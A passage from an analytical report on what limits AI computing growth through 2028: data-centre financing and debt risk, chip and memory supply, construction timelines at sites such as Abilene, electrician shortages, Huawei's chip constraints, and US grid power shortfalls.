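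Even with Google's support, the Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 chip debt. Epoch AI suspects that lenders are charging extra for the risk of construction delays and for the limits on Google's promise, which takes effect only once the lease on a building begins. Until then, lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the work. The two loans differ in other ways, so the gap is weak evidence for any one cause, but it fits the idea that slow construction raises borrowing costs, in which case the physical and financial limits are not really separate.

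Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. The case supports this for 2026, since investors lent a young company several times its yearly revenue at single-digit interest rates. It is weaker evidence for 2028, because Anthropic's annualised revenue grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, and a lender who had backed a slower-growing developer on the same terms would be less satisfied now.

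The amount of support needed is a further problem. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone, another large asset manager, describe the $35 billion deal as the first on a platform meant to finance more than 20 GW through 2028. At $29 billion of support per gigawatt, 20 GW would need $580 billion, more than two and a half times the total guarantees in Cape Fear Advisors' count, including Nvidia's in Ohio. The actual peak would be lower, because the exposure shrinks as customers pay and because lenders may ask for less support if the first deals perform well. Even so, suppliers could become unwilling to provide more support while lenders still have money to lend.

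### The central banks' warnings

Central banks are more worried than Epoch AI, mainly because they are considering what happens if AI loans go bad. In December 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) warned that a fall in asset prices could lead to losses on these loans. It expected companies to finance about half of the planned investment externally. In November 2026, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that trouble in one market was more likely to spread to others, though it added that such spillovers had so far been limited.

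Financing is circular when a supplier helps to fund its own customers. A chipmaker may buy shares in a cloud company and guarantee its debt, and the cloud company then spends the borrowed money on the chipmaker's products. This is reasonable while demand is strong, because the supplier knows the market better than an insurer does. But customers would default mostly in a slump in AI demand, when used chips fetch little and the supplier's own sales are falling. Broadcom would then owe the most on its guarantee when it was least able to pay. Bankers call this wrong-way risk, and it makes a supplier's guarantee worth less than the same guarantee from, say, a food company.

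The Bank of England put the hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Unlike the Fed, the Bank included debt already issued along with leases, purchases and guarantees, and it looked at a different set of companies. The trillion-dollar difference between their figures therefore isn't evidence that the risk grew after the Fed's count.

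The Fed's findings on who would bear the losses are more useful. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds hold the riskier debt of data-centre developers. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, developers, private credit funds and utilities. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that investors sell more in a panic when nobody knows where the risk is. In the Fed's survey of only 23 market contacts, 20 (87%) named AI as a salient risk, up from 50% in May.

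Some lenders had become choosier by late November. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) relays reports that Citi and JPMorgan were trying to pass AI loans on to others and that some private credit funds were turning down data-centre deals. Unsecured notes of the AI cloud company CoreWeave were trading at about 74 cents on the dollar, a yield of around 18%. At that rate, the gigawatt in the example would need $19.6 billion of revenue a year, nearly a third more. Yet SpaceX had just borrowed $32 billion to pay for access to chips. So far, doubts about returns have made borrowing more expensive for weaker builders but have not cut off the stronger ones.

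The Bank of England and Epoch AI can both be right, because easy lending in 2026 allows construction to go ahead but also leaves more debt that can go bad later. Which effect matters more depends on how expected AI revenue changes, which neither organisation tries to forecast.

Patkar and colleagues also expected no financing bottleneck, but they warned that a sharp fall in interest rates during a slowdown would make lending less attractive to insurers and pension funds, which buy this debt for its yield. In late 2026, however, government bond yields were close to their highest in two decades in several rich countries, and the Bank of England thought AI borrowing itself might be pushing up real interest rates.

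### What a funding stop would do

If funding stopped, it would probably be because earnings had started to disappoint. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Fed's contacts worried that a slowdown in AI earnings could cause broad stock-market declines. Lower share prices would make it harder for companies to raise money the way Alphabet did, and lenders would ask for higher rates or more guarantees.

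The five hyperscalers' capex was roughly equal to their operating cash flow in mid-2026, so if lending stopped in 2027, they could keep spending at about that rate as long as cash flow held up. They would have to give up dividends and share buybacks. Their spending would still be far above its 2025 level, but it would stop growing, which is serious for suppliers that have planned for 50% more. Developers and AI cloud companies without large profits of their own would have to halt new projects almost at once.

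Orders for future capacity would fall first, though existing contracts would slow the fall. Part of the $1.93 trillion of purchase commitments is in take-or-pay contracts, under which a customer owes money even if it no longer wants the goods. Half-built sites would also often be worth finishing. An owner who has spent $10 billion on a $14 billion building would compare its future rent with only the remaining $4 billion, because the first $10 billion is gone either way.

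Running capacity would react even more slowly. Suppose builders add 20 GW in 2026, 30 GW in 2027 and 40 GW in 2028, raising the world's capacity from 30 GW at the end of 2025 to 120 GW at the end of 2028. If funding stopped at the start of 2027, and this halved 2028's openings but left 2027's untouched, capacity would still reach 100 GW by the end of 2028. That would be a shortfall of 17%, even if companies had cancelled most of their orders for 2029 and 2030. A stop at the start of 2028 would barely affect that year's AI work.

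Finished data centres would keep running because most of their cost is already paid. In the break-even example, electricity and other running costs come to about $1.5 billion a year. Covering them at a 70% margin takes $2.1 billion of revenue, while justifying construction takes $14.9 billion a year. Revenue could therefore fall by 86% before switching the site off made financial sense. If the owner goes bankrupt, lenders can sell the site to a buyer who pays a fraction of the original price and can profitably charge much less for the use of the same chips.

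It is less certain that customers would see lower prices. Falling chip rents would push the price of AI down, but a developer that had been using investors' money to sell below cost would have to charge more or close, and the survivors would have fewer competitors. Developers short of cash would also do less research, since training fewer models is the fastest way for them to save money. Firms might end up with plenty of cheap capacity but models that improve more slowly.

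The first effect on the wider economy would be the lost construction. AI investment was 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, so halving it would reduce GDP by about 0.7% before counting imports, and foreign makers of chips and servers would bear a large part of that. Electricians and builders would lose work within months. Losses at insurers, funds and banks could do more damage if they led lenders to cut credit to unrelated businesses, though lower interest rates would help some borrowers. Companies could keep automating office tasks with AI, perhaps faster, because companies with falling sales look for ways to cut costs.

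Cheap capacity wouldn't last as long as it did after the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, which the Fed's report compares to the present boom. The fibre-optic cable from that boom stayed usable for decades after its first owners went bankrupt. A chip that enters service in 2027 will be near the end of its life by 2032 or 2033, and if nobody pays to replace it, the data centre's capacity for AI work will start to fall.

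## How soon chip orders become running servers

A company that has raised the money still has to wait for chips and for a powered building to put them in. Chips take months to make and install. The building takes one to two years, and some of its electrical equipment takes longer. Companies order both at once, so the servers start running when the later of the two is ready.

### From wafer to rack

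An AI chip does its calculations on a logic die, a piece of silicon that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC cuts from a wafer. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC then sets the logic and memory side by side on a silicon base with thousands of tiny wires. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's process for it is CoWoS. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM in one package.

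Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before it ships. The memory must arrive before packaging starts. Server makers mount the chips on boards, build the boards into racks and test them. At the data centre, technicians connect the racks to power, coolant and the network, then run them under load to find faulty parts before customers use the servers.

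Installation can be quick. Oracle delivered the first racks to OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, in June 2025, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the first building was fully running by late September. So a chip could go from wafer to use in about seven months, plus the time for server assembly and transport. For a newer campus nearby, Epoch AI allows six months between the end of construction and full operation, which would bring the total closer to ten months. These totals don't include the time a new customer has to wait behind everyone who ordered earlier.

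### What limits chip output

In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and, by value, over 90% of its high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on output that year.

Because little besides AI chips uses HBM, these four companies would buy nearly all of it even in a glut, so their 90% share doesn't prove a shortage. The shares matter more when the four want to make more chips. They can get more logic dies by outbidding phone and laptop companies for TSMC's production, but they have almost nobody left to outbid for HBM and packaging, so the supply of both has to grow. Logic dies aren't plentiful either, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes all three inputs as in tight supply since 2023.

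Packaging has grown fastest of the three. Trade estimates used by Epoch AI put TSMC's packaging capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Without further expansion, TSMC could package 780,000–900,000 wafers in 2026, around 40% more than went into the chips shipped in 2025. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, 31% more than the 4.5 million it sold in 2025. Packaging alone should therefore not have limited Nvidia's production in 2026, unless larger packages or other customers used the extra capacity.

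Memory supply looks tighter. Memory made up more than half of the four designers' spending on chip components in 2025, and its price has since raised builders' budgets more than that of any other part. Even so, supply has been growing quickly. The total memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips has grown about 4- to 4.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, though part of that growth comes from faster memory rather than more of it. Memory makers can switch some production from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory, which leaves less for phones and PCs. To increase output further, they need new factories, which take years to build.

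TSMC's largest chip package in 2026 has 5.5 times the area of the largest die its machines can print. TSMC plans to raise that to 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028. The largest 2028 package would use about two and a half times as much packaging capacity as the largest 2026 one, so the number of packaged chips could stop growing while their combined computing power keeps rising.

The supply of logic chips could also become a tighter limit by then. The 12% is an average over all of TSMC's recent processes, but Nvidia's next generation, Feynman, will reportedly use a new process that TSMC aims to have in production by 2028. New processes start with little capacity, and Nvidia may need a large share of it.

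### From empty land to a running site

Construction crews clear and level the land, pour foundations, put up a steel frame and add the roof. They then install transformers, switchgear, backup power and cooling. On a large campus they stagger work on several buildings, so the first can earn money while others are still steel frames. The Abilene campus is the best publicly documented example.

| Date | Progress at Abilene | Running IT power |
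|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | land clearing begins | – |
| June 2025 | first building nearly finished, first racks arrive | – |
| September 2025 | 1 building running | 103 MW |
| December 2025 | 2 buildings | 206 MW |
| May 2026 | 4 buildings | 412 MW |
| September 2026 | 6 buildings | 618 MW |
| November 2026 | 8 buildings (estimate) | 824 MW |

The first building took 16 months from land clearing to full operation, and the whole campus took about 29. The last row is less certain than the one before it because Oracle confirmed in September that it had delivered six buildings but gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI estimated their progress from how long an earlier building had taken.

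These times exclude everything before construction begins. Delivery can take more than four years from the purchase of the land, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

Epoch AI's satellite database now covers 86 sites, which Epoch AI estimates hold 44% of the world's AI compute. It found that since August 2024 the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months (3.3-fold growth a year), while the record for IT power has doubled every ten months (2.3-fold a year). Chips that do 40% more computation per watt each year would roughly account for the difference.

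The sites that Epoch AI listed in June 2026 imply slower growth in the computing capacity of the largest site. Epoch expected SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and Meta's Hyperion campus to set a record of 3.7 million in January 2028. At the old pace, the record would be about 6.5 million by then. Under the known plans, it would double roughly every ten months if Meta finishes on time. Companies may have larger sites that nobody has spotted, but there is little time left to start one that would be running by January 2028.

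Satellite images show whether a building is finished much better than whether its servers are running. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, Epoch AI had counted four Abilene buildings as running in April 2026, then halved its estimate after Oracle mentioned that only 200 MW was operational. The third and fourth buildings had looked finished in March, but Epoch AI now thinks they were not in full use until about two months later.

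### Which projects are late

The same month, the Financial Times reported that nearly 40% of the US data-centre projects due in 2026 were at risk of delay, an estimate from the satellite-analysis company SynMax. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, SynMax looks for milestones such as land clearing and foundations, then checks them against public statements, permits and interviews.

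Two of the sites SynMax flagged are OpenAI's, both in Texas. In Shackelford County, near Abilene, the developer Vantage had promised the first of ten buildings for the second half of 2026. Images from early April showed six cleared plots with construction on only one, and SynMax thought 2027 was more realistic. In Milam County, it saw one building going up on a planned 1.2 GW site. OpenAI replied that its build-out was on schedule and would speed up. Oracle said every site it was developing for OpenAI was on time, and SB Energy, the developer at Milam, said its project was on pace to be one of the fastest ever.

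SynMax was probably right about Shackelford. A filing with the state of Texas gives February 2027 as the completion date for the first building. In *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, Epoch AI expects that building to be fully running in August 2027; a month earlier, it expected January. The disagreement is partly about what the dates refer to, since Vantage's date was for handing the building to its tenant, not for switching on the servers. But completion in February 2027 would miss even that date. Construction is active, and Epoch AI expects all ten buildings to be running by November 2028. Thomas (2026), in *Texas Clears the Way*, reports that construction was well underway in October, but that the permit for a power plant big enough for the whole campus came only in November.

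Milam is harder to judge. Regulatory filings give October 2026 as the handover date for its first building. The steel frame and part of the roof were up in March, and in July Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* showed no chips running, which is consistent with that schedule. Abilene was the only large Texas site in the group that SynMax expected to finish on time, according to Index.vn, a news site that summarised the Financial Times article. Six of Abilene's eight buildings were ready by September. SynMax's record on these three sites is decent, but they are too few to confirm an estimate about the whole country.

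SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) also found that builders are getting faster. Across 138 projects due in 2025, the median build took five months less than the firm's older data had suggested, and large campuses went up as fast as smaller sites. Builders can get faster and still finish late if their promises have become more ambitious. Developers had said that nearly 600 projects, with over 30 GW of capacity, would open in 2026. By April SynMax thought about 200 of them, with 10 GW, were likely to. That would be slightly less than the 11 GW it counts for 2025, in a year when the largest companies' spending roughly doubled.

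Knuhtsen and colleagues dispute a claim, which spread after a Bloomberg article in April, that half of 2026 capacity would be late or cancelled. The figures came from Sightline Climate, which counted 12 GW expected in the United States in 2026 and only 5 GW under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues say the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves. They argue that inexperienced developers had announced most of the "missing" capacity, often without financing or equipment orders, and that nobody should have expected it in 2026. Their own forecast of what hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of the year had moved by only about 1% over six months.

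SemiAnalysis sells that forecast, so it has reason to praise it. A forecast can also stay stable while developers break their promises, if the forecasters never believed them. Knuhtsen and colleagues themselves describe several real delays. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne promised the cloud company Nebius 100 MW by the end of 2025, but only about 25 MW was running in mid-December. The shell had gone up very quickly, but suppliers delivered late and the cooling equipment took months to install. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the first 50 MW took 10 or 11 months instead of four, a pace they still call very fast.

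Knuhtsen and colleagues expect Oracle's New Mexico campus to have no power before 2029, because a gas pipeline lacks approval. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* found that images from June were consistent with completion in 2028. Images of construction can't show whether a pipeline has been approved, so the later date seems more likely.

The sites due in 2027 matter more for AI's effect by 2028. In June, SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) found some projects ahead of schedule, but about 4.5 GW pushed back to late 2027. Many of the projects due in the last quarter of 2027 had not cleared their land by June 2026. At the same point in their schedules, June 2024, half of the projects originally due in the last quarter of 2025 had done so. At Abilene's pace, a site that cleared its land in December 2026 would have its first building running in April 2028.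 Much of the capacity that misses 2027 could therefore still arrive in 2028, but it would run for only part of that year.

### Electricians and pipefitters

Construction executives blame part of the delay on a shortage of electricians and pipefitters. Pipefitters matter more now because liquid-cooled racks need coolant pipes as well as cables. Index.vn reports that labour costs have risen by as much as 30% in remote places. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck* describes homebuilders in Texas who finish late because they can't match what data centres pay electricians.

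*GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates how many workers the build-out needs. It assumes each megawatt of new data-centre capacity takes 5 person-years of work on site, and each megawatt of new power generation takes 6. An AI data centre needs about 1,800 electrician-hours per megawatt, compared with 200–400 for an ordinary office building. CSIS applies these rates to three scenarios for AI investment.

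| Scenario | What happens to investment | Extra skilled workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | peaks in 2025, as in the dot-com boom | about 63,000 |
| Middle | rises until 2028, as with personal computers | more than 100,000 |
| High | keeps rising through 2030, as with electrification | about 140,000 |

Spending in 2026 has already ruled out the low scenario. The high one includes 50 GW of new generation by 2030. If builders add as much data-centre capacity, CSIS's rates give

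*50,000 MW × (5 + 6) = 550,000 person-years*

or 110,000 workers a year for five years, not far from its own total. More than half of them would be building power plants.

The rate of 5 person-years per megawatt for data centres seems plausible. At that rate, Abilene's 824 MW would take 4,120 person-years, or an average of about 1,700 workers over 29 months. If the rate applies to the whole facility's 1.2 GW, the average is about 2,500, which is close to Epoch AI's figure of a few thousand. CSIS holds the rate fixed, but prefabrication, in which factories deliver power and cooling equipment as finished modules, moves some of the work off site.

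The shortage of electricians looks more local than national. Ten gigawatts of data centres a year would employ about 9,000 electricians at CSIS's rate, whereas the US government expects 81,000 openings for electricians a year across the economy. But a campus may need hundreds at once in a sparsely populated county, and these electricians often need experience with high-density power systems. Training more is slow because an apprenticeship takes four to five years. Instructors are also hard to recruit, because experienced data-centre electricians can earn $80,000–120,000, while a teaching job often pays $50,000–70,000.

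### Power without chips in China

China has plenty of electricity, but a shortage of advanced chips limits the computing power of its data centres. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the country's largest AI data centres, yet Epoch AI found that it has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

| | Horinger | Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | October 2023 | May 2024 |
| First building running | June 2025 | September 2025 |
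| IT power, November 2026 | 170 MW | 824 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,019,000 |
| H100-equivalents per MW | 476 | 1,237 |

Huawei's Horinger data centre has about a fifth of Abilene's IT power, and each megawatt supports less than half as much computing because Huawei's chips are less efficient. Its first building took 20 months to build, four more than Abilene's, so slow construction explains little of the gap in computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, about a quarter of the rack space in the surrounding district is empty. This is consistent with a chip shortage, although new districts often take time to fill.

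Memory is the main reason Huawei can't make more chips. US export controls limit its access to foreign high-bandwidth memory, and China's own production of it is only starting to grow. Epoch AI estimates that about half of Huawei's 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 will use slower memory instead. These chips are better suited to processing a user's input than to generating the answer. Huawei's total output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

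More Chinese memory will be of limited help. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable HBM will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but that its lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. China as a whole is less constrained than Huawei because its builders can buy some foreign chips. Still, *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a forecast that the country's computing power will grow from 1,037 exaflops at the end of 2025 to 2,782 in 2028, or about 39% a year. That is slower than the fourfold growth in power capacity that Morgan Stanley expects over the same years, which would come on top of gains in chip efficiency.

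### What money can speed up by 2028

Counting back from the end of 2028 shows which delays builders can still do something about.

| Step | Typical time | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Make and install chips | 7–10 months | early to mid-2028 |
| Clear land and get a first building running | 16–24 months | December 2026 to August 2027 |
| Build a factory for electrical equipment | 2–3 years, before it delivers anything | 2025 or 2026 |
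| Train an electrician | 4–5 years | 2023 or 2024 |

Extra spending is most effective at the construction stage. Suppose a person-year of construction labour costs $150,000. At CSIS's rate, 1 GW of data centres would need $750 million of labour, and paying 30% more would add $225 million. Leaving 1 GW of chips idle costs about $600 million a month on Epoch AI's figures, so the higher wages would pay for themselves if the site opened about 11 days sooner. Builders can also pay for overtime, prefabricated modules or temporary structures. In 2025 Meta put chips in climate-controlled tents before the permanent buildings were ready. This gave it the fastest project in SynMax's data, although its 11 projects were slower than average overall.

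Deliveries of electrical equipment are harder to speed up. Most critical items take more than a year to arrive, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, and suppliers quote three to five years for bushings, the insulated parts that manufacturers need before they can deliver the largest transformers. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold out their main product lines for three to four years. Hitachi announced a new US plant in September 2025 but doesn't expect it to open until 2028. Some American builders have turned to Chinese suppliers, which increases the amount of equipment available. Others pay in advance for a place in the queue, which helps a rich company but delays another buyer.

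A hyperscaler that prepays can get memory sooner, but other customers get less until memory makers have more production lines. Google has rented 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 for about $920 million a month through June 2029, according to SynMax. The deal lets Google use the GPUs without waiting for its own buildings, but it doesn't add to the world's computing power because SpaceX already had the chips.

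A new site built at Abilene's pace could open by the end of 2028 if builders start clearing land by August 2027, about eight months from now. Sites started later would have to go up faster than Abilene did to add to AI work in 2028. Extra spending in 2028 could still fill finished buildings with chips if TSMC and the memory makers have expanded enough by then to supply them.

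## Whether electricity and local consent will delay sites

In the United States, connecting a data centre to the grid often takes longer than building it. Rabobank, a Dutch bank, estimates that a connection takes 36 to 84 months and construction 12 to 24. A developer who applied in December 2026 and waited in line would get power at the end of 2029 at the earliest. According to *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), the sites that opened in 2024 and 2025 avoided this wait because their developers had secured power in 2022 and 2023, before the rush. Developers of later sites have to find a way round the queue, and they also need permits from officials whose voters increasingly object to data centres.

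### From request to connection

A developer first asks the utility or regional grid operator for a certain amount of power. Engineers add the site to a computer model of the grid at its busiest hour to see which lines and transformers would overload. The developer gets a cost estimate for the upgrades and decides whether to go on. A further study determines how to connect the site physically, which adds to the cost. If the developer accepts this added cost, the two sides sign an agreement and the utility starts work. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) describes these steps for new power plants, which wait in a separate but similar queue. For agreements signed in 2023, the median wait from request to signature was 34 months.

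Much of the delay comes from requests to connect projects that will never be built. A request costs little, so developers file several for one project and see where they get the best offer. When a project withdraws, engineers remove the upgrades it would have paid for from their model and may have to redo the studies of every project behind it in the queue. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had more than 410 GW of requests from large users, nearly five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 GW of that to be phantom demand from data centres. Lichtenberg reported that by August the total had passed 474 GW and the governor had ordered an audit of the data-centre projects.

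Utilities can deliver power to a data centre later than they promised. A large site receives power at high voltage and needs a substation, with transformers and circuit breakers, to lower the voltage to a level it can use. *US Grid Constraints*, a SemiAnalysis article (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), describes utilities that promise 500 MW for 2027 and later change the date to 2029 because they can't get the transformers and breakers sooner. Many of these utilities pay no penalty for the delay.

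### Enough energy but too little capacity

A grid can have plenty of electricity over a year and still be unable to take on a new data centre. Suppose a region's power plants can reliably supply 100 GW. Customers use 55 GW on average but 85 GW on the hottest afternoon, and the grid operator must keep another 15% of that peak, about 13 GW, in reserve in case plants fail.

*headroom = reliable supply − peak demand − reserve = 100 − 85 − 13 = 2 GW*

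The region has an average of 45 GW of idle generating capacity, but it can guarantee only 2 GW to a customer that runs around the clock.

The supply a grid can rely on is much less than its power plants' rated capacity. Grid planners discount each plant's capacity according to how likely it is to be running when power is short, which is often around sunset in summer. American developers are adding more than 20 GW of solar panels and more than 20 GW of batteries a year. After the discount, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues count barely 15 GW a year of new reliable capacity from plants of every kind, and factories and homes need some of that too. They expect national headroom to turn negative by 2027. PJM, the largest US grid operator, which covers Virginia's data centres and much of the Midwest, has already fallen short of its reserve target. Its auction for 2027/28 secured a reserve of 14.4%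 instead of 20%, a gap of about 6.5 GW.

### How much electricity data centres will need

Some forecasts estimate the energy that data centres use in a year, and others estimate the power they may draw at one moment. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates annual energy by multiplying the number of servers in use by what each one draws. It estimates that US data centres of all kinds used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, 4.7% of the country's electricity, and will use 464 TWh in 2028. The previous edition gave a range of 325–580 TWh for 2028, according to the American Public Power Association, so the new estimate is near the middle of that range.

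Smith and colleagues forecast how much electricity the expected servers would use if all of them could get power. They don't model grid shortages, so their forecast can't show whether all the servers will get it. The forecast is also sensitive to how heavily the servers are used. In one variant, inference chips are busier and draw more power when idle, which raises consumption in 2030 by a fifth without any additional equipment.

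In 2025, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that US data centres would use about 430 TWh in 2030, a third less than the 649 TWh Smith and colleagues project. Steady growth from 2024 would put the IEA's figure for 2028 at about 330 TWh. The IEA's April 2026 report, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, keeps its worldwide projection close to the one it made in 2025, with consumption rising from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap between the US projections to different assumptions about how many servers will ship. Their shipment data run to late 2025, so their figure is the better guide to 2028.

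The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, looks at peak demand instead. According to Utility Dive, NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, published in January 2026, projects that summer peak demand will grow by 224 GW over ten years, 69% more than the previous year's edition projected, and attributes most of the growth to data centres. In testimony for NERC in March, Robb (2026) said that 13 of 23 regions faced a capacity shortage at some point in the decade.

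The demand figures NERC collects from utilities are probably too high. Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026), in *Review of NERC’s 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, put the data-centre growth in utility forecasts at about 90 GW by 2030, while an estimate based on chip supply would allow about 65 GW. Several utilities may count the same project, and many of them earn more if they can justify building more. NERC also counts planned data centres more generously than planned power plants, which it includes only once they have a signed connection agreement. Brooks and colleagues wrote for environmental groups, and their chip estimate dates from 2024, before much of the growth in chip output. But NERC's forecast for total US electricity use also looks high. Smith and colleagues' percentages imply growth of about 35% from 2024 to 2030, while IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through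 2030* gives 2.1% for 2025 and nearly 2% a year after that, or about 13% in all.

| Forecast | Edition | What it gives | Average draw in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab | December 2024 | 325–580 TWh in 2028 | 37–66 GW |
| Berkeley Lab | June 2026 | 464 TWh in 2028 | 53 GW |
| IEA | 2025 | about 430 TWh in 2030 (330 TWh in 2028 at steady growth) | 38 GW |
| Utilities, collected by NERC | January 2026 | about 90 GW of growth by 2030 | – |

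The gigawatt figure for the same data centres also depends on what is being measured. An average draw of 53 GW corresponds to about 76 GW of capacity if the sites run at 70% of capacity. It corresponds to 106 GW of grid connections if, as Smith and colleagues assume, data centres use only half of the connection they request because they want spare circuits and room for maintenance. Comparing the 106 GW with the output of power plants would show a shortage twice as large as the servers' average draw would cause.

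### What Morgan Stanley's shortfall counts

The most widely quoted estimates of a US power shortage come from Morgan Stanley, which has published at least three in ten months.

| Date | Period | Shortfall before workarounds | After workarounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | through 2028 | 44 GW | about 13 GW |
| February 2026 | by 2028 | about 49 GW | – |
| August 2026 | 2026–2028 | 38 GW | – |

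The larger shortfall figures compare the power that data centres would need with what they can expect from ordinary grid connections. Morgan Stanley's *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck* (2026) puts demand at 74 GW by 2028 and the shortfall at 49 GW. The bank's analysts expected data centres to make up the shortfall with ways round the grid queue, which they call "time-to-power solutions". *Morgan Stanley sees up to 20% shortage of US power* (2025) lists how much they hoped each would supply: 15–20 GW from gas turbines, 5–8 GW from fuel cells and 5–15 GW from data centres next to nuclear plants. Bitcoin miners were also converting sites that already had power into data centres.

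The three quantified sources add up to 25–43 GW, which would leave a gap of 1 to 19 GW. The bank's 13 GW implies that it counted on about 31 GW. If 13 GW is "as much as 20%" of demand, total demand would be about 65 GW. The rise to 49 GW three months later therefore came from the bank expecting more data centres, not less power for them.

The reason the figure fell to 38 GW in August is less clear. More sites may have secured power, or the bank may have counted a shorter period. If the workarounds still supplied 31 GW, the remaining shortfall would be 7 GW. In November, the bank expected 5 GW of US IT capacity to slip from 2028 to 2029, which comes to 6.5 GW with cooling and other loads. The two figures are close partly by luck, since sites slip for other reasons too. Still, the capacity the bank expected to be delayed by a year was about a sixth of the 38 GW shortfall it had published in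 August.

### Power's share of the cost

Opinions differ on whether those workarounds will arrive. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* assumes that electricity is the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. In a December 2025 essay listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, Epoch AI researchers argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. According to Ostrovsky, their main argument is that energy costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the power.

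This can be checked with the break-even example, in which a site with 1 GW of IT power uses about 8 million megawatt-hours a year and everything except electricity costs $9.8 billion a year. Rabobank puts grid power for data centres at $90–95 per megawatt-hour and power from an on-site plant at $100–165.

| Source of power | Price per megawatt-hour | Yearly bill | Share of the site's yearly cost |
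|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $75 | $0.6bn | 6% |
| Grid | $90–95 | $0.7–0.8bn | 7% |
| On-site, cheapest | $100 | $0.8bn | 8% |
| On-site, dearest | $165 | $1.3bn | 12% |

Rabobank estimates that power makes up 10–15% of total cost. Powering a gigawatt of chips from the most expensive on-site plant instead of the grid adds about $0.6 billion a year, roughly the cost of leaving those chips idle for one month. A builder who can get power even a few months earlier should pay the premium.

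The premium is higher if the plant is needed only until the grid connection arrives. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, put the cost of a power plant for 1 GW of IT equipment at about $5 billion. At 8% interest, that is $0.5 billion a year over 20 years but $1.25 billion a year over five, excluding gas. The owner can reduce the loss by selling the generators or keeping them as backup.

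Holbrook and colleagues go further, saying an AI developer can earn back the price of the plant in 20 days. That assumes revenue of $100 billion a year per gigawatt at a 90% margin, which only a company selling scarce access to a leading model could hope for. Nine months earlier, Pandey and colleagues, also at SemiAnalysis, had estimated an AI cloud's annual revenue at $10–12 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, $5 billion is about five months of revenue, so the conclusion still holds but with much less room for error.

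### Turbines, engines and transformers

A builder can pay more to get a turbine ahead of others, but the supply of turbines won't grow until manufacturers expand. Holbrook and colleagues found that by September 2026, the first free production slots for gas turbines were after 2030. One buyer had paid 16% over the contract price to take over somebody else's slot, or 46% with all costs included. The large transformers that connect a power plant to the grid take three to four years to arrive, about twice as long as they used to. As a result, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect less than 10 GW of new gas plants on the grid in each of 2026 and 2027.

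Builders have turned to equipment that utilities seldom buy.

| Equipment | Wait for delivery | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines based on jet engines | 18–36 months in late 2025, longer since | $1,700–2,000 |
| Piston engines running on gas | 15–24 months | $1,700–2,000 |
| Fuel cells | from about 90 days | – |

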